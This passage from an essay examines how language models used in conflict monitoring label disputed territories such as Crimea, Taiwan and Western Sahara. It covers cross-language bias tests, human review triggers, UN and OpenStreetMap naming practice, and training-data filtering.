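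The direction of the differences matters too. Suppose that in 10 of the 12 reports each side's language produced the label that suited that side, and in the other 2 the reverse happened. If language had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the model's labels probably favour whichever side's language the report is in.

Limits should vary by field. The number of deaths should never change with the language. Swapping the names of the two armies should change the actors recorded, but should not cause a battle to be classified as an attack on civilians.

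A small test that finds no label changes doesn't show that they are rare. In Muki and Owolabi's study, AfroConfliBERT changed none of its labels under 15 trivial edits to Cameroonian reports, but the 95% interval for the rate of label changes still extends to 21.8%. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no changes in n reports, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, so showing that it is below 2% takes about 150 reports with no changes.

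Researchers have tried the two halves of such a test separately. Li and colleagues asked about ownership in the claimants' languages, while Muki and Owolabi changed actors and loaded phrases in descriptions of violence. Nobody appears to have combined them on event records from disputed territory. The combined test is expensive, mainly because of the translation, and the monitor has to repeat it whenever the model changes. The test also needs agreed records, because comparing languages can't reveal a mistake the model makes in all of them.

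### Human review of contested fields

For Cameroon, Muki and Owolabi estimated that people would need to check about 47% of events, chosen by the model's lack of confidence. That criterion would work poorly for territory, because a model can be quite certain that Dzhankoi is in Russia. Better triggers don't depend on the model:

- the place is on a list of disputed areas
- control of it changed recently
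- the sources disagree
- the report contains words such as "separatist", "liberated" or "occupied"

For example, a monitor might record 10,000 events a month, of which 600 meet one of these conditions (both numbers are invented). Reviewing all 600, plus a random 2% of the other 9,400, would take 788 checks. Reviewing 47% of all events would take 4,700. The random sample shows how often the conditions miss a problem.

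The UN already reviews its maps selectively. Its 1997 guidelines require the cartographic section to clear any map before publication, including on the internet. The section consults the UN's lawyers or the Secretary-General's office when necessary. Once a map has been cleared, the department can republish it unaltered without another review, unless political or policy changes call for one. The UN's current editorial guidance still requires clearance. At the WHO, the UN's health agency, the legal office clears all maps except those based entirely on the WHO's own unmodified templates.

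A conflict monitor could reduce its review work in the same way. Two people would review the reference entry for Dzhankoi once, and again only when control or a named body's position changes. After each explosion, they would need to read the fields that vary from event to event, particularly the actor, but would not need to reconsider Crimea's status.

Reviewers have their own opinions about territory, so they need written definitions and a way to record disagreement. Hiding the model's entry until they have made their own may keep them from deferring to it, although the evidence that officials defer to algorithms is mixed. Each field should also show whether a person, a lookup or a model filled it, and which version of the model, so that every record a faulty version produced can be found and corrected. No published trial has tested any of these arrangements on disputed territory.

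### Changing the model

Further training made Muki and Owolabi's adapted models much more accurate at classifying events. The researchers also looked at which word or punctuation mark most influenced AfroConfliBERT in each of 20 events. It was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 60% of them and a punctuation mark in the other 40%. The model may therefore have partly learned the layout of ACLED's notes, in which case it could do worse on ordinary news reports.

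A developer could fine-tune a model on records with separate control and status fields, so that it learns not to change the status. This is only a proposal. Fine-tuning would be less reliable than a lookup for known places, but it might help with summaries, where the model has to write its own sentences.

A more drastic option is to filter the model's training data. Bergmanis and colleagues did this for TildeOpen by blacklisting propaganda sites and filtering Russian documents by topic. They consider much of the blacklisting legally required, because the EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022. The topic filter was their own decision, and they know of no earlier model trained this way.

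Their main argument is that censorship skews the Russian text that models are trained on. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people may write about LGBT issues, so Russian web pages on these subjects mostly contain the permitted view. A model trained on them would present that view as a consensus, even though it results from the law. This argument is stronger than the claim that Russian text is false, because it would apply to any language in which a government had silenced one side.

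Bergmanis and colleagues applied their topic filter only to Russian, which is a weakness. They write that the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express a range of views. But the corpus includes Turkish and Serbian, and state-controlled outlets supply most of the state media pages in both. They applied no equivalent filter to Serbian text about Kosovo or Turkish text about northern Cyprus. The model's training data therefore reflects a decision about which country's censorship called for special treatment.

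The objection that a filter embeds its maker's view is correct, but leaving the text in also has a political effect. Bergmanis and colleagues at least explain what they removed and why, so others can dispute their choices. They concede that the filter may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from Russian forums.

Nobody knows whether the filter worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues ran no political bias tests, and training a second model without the filter for comparison would have cost too much. They warn that TildeOpen may still produce Russian propaganda. The filter could also make the model less useful for conflict monitoring, since a model trained on little Russian text about the war may be worse at understanding Russian reports of it.

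### Three policies for wording

Whatever the database stores, a monitor still has to print something on a map or in a weekly summary. It can follow the UN, report only who is in control, or list every claim. The table shows what each policy might produce:

| Territory | Follow UN positions | Report control only | List all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Autonomous Republic of Crimea, Ukraine | Crimea, governed by Russia | Crimea, claimed by Russia and Ukraine |
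| Taiwan | Taiwan, Province of China | Taiwan, governed from Taipei | Taiwan, claimed by the governments in Beijing and Taipei |
| Western Sahara | Western Sahara, a Non-Self-Governing Territory | Western Sahara, governed partly by Morocco and partly by the Sahrawi Republic | Western Sahara, claimed by Morocco and the Polisario Front |

Western Sahara lies south of Morocco on the Atlantic coast. The Polisario Front is an independence movement, and the Sahrawi Republic is the state it has proclaimed there.

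The UN column follows UN-Habitat's *Guidelines standards* (2022), a guide for staff of the UN agency for towns and cities. Organisations in the UN system have little choice about such terms. The WHO, for example, follows them as a matter of policy. Other organisations may find the terms attractive because using them lets an organisation point to an outside authority. Russia objects to the wording on Crimea, and Morocco, which regards Western Sahara as its own, has reason to object to a label that leaves the territory's future open. That label also can't be used to fill in a form that asks for a country.

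The wording on Taiwan is the hardest to defend as neutral. UN-Habitat bases it on General Assembly resolution 2758 of 1971, but the passages it quotes are about who represents China at the UN, not who owns Taiwan. Staff may add a footnote that disclaims any opinion on Taiwan's legal status, but the name it follows calls Taiwan a province. In Ko's test of chatbots, answers that used "province of China" failed automatically.

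UN practice also varies by territory. The guide uses both names in "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" and supplies a footnote about the dispute between Argentina and Britain, which comes close to listing all claims. For Palestine, it tells staff not to invent terms such as "Occupied State of Palestine". That rule would also be useful for language models, which can easily blend two official phrases into one that nobody has approved.

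OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers, shows that a control-only policy can be applied inconsistently. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories* gives physical control as the general rule and applies it to Taiwan, which China would object to. By the same rule Crimea should be in Russia, but the map puts it in both countries. The volunteers' data group chose this in 2014, when the situation seemed unstable, and later decided to put Crimea in Russia. The foundation that runs the project reversed that decision without explanation. As of 2023, the map also kept Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia, which doesn't control them.

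Ukrainians have the clearest objection to reporting only who controls territory, since this can make a conquest look like an ordinary border. Dobrovolsky and zverok both made this complaint about Natural Earth. In Western Sahara, the policy requires a dated line between the two administrations. Word choice is also difficult there. For example, the OpenStreetMap wiki describes Morocco's part as "occupied", which is a judgement about legal right as well as control.

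Even the seemingly fairest approach, listing every claim, requires someone to decide what counts as one. *Mapping disputed boundaries*, a proposal by OpenStreetMap volunteers, would include only current, official and verifiable claims from a fixed list of claimants. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, no proposal for recording rival claims has been completed, and Beijing and Taipei formally claim all of each other's territory. A literal list would therefore name two claimants for a riot in Shanghai. Beijing would object to seeing Taipei listed as an equal claimant, and many Ukrainians would object to seeing Russia listed beside Ukraine.

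For conflict monitoring, the best default is the kind of attributed statement that would also suit chatbots, with a date for who is in control. The control and status fields of the Dzhankoi record contain the wording for Crimea. For Taiwan, "self-governing and claimed by China" gives the main facts. For an event in Western Sahara, the summary would name whoever governs that location and add that the UN lists the territory as non-self-governing. These phrases are too long for some map labels, which can use the place name alone.

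No study has compared how readers respond to these policies, but there is some evidence that instructing the model is an unreliable way to enforce one. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to respect territories' internationally recognised status, its answers on Crimea agreed across languages, but those on Taiwan no longer did. A monitor should therefore keep one approved phrase for each place in the reference list and have a program insert it, so the model never has to word the claim.
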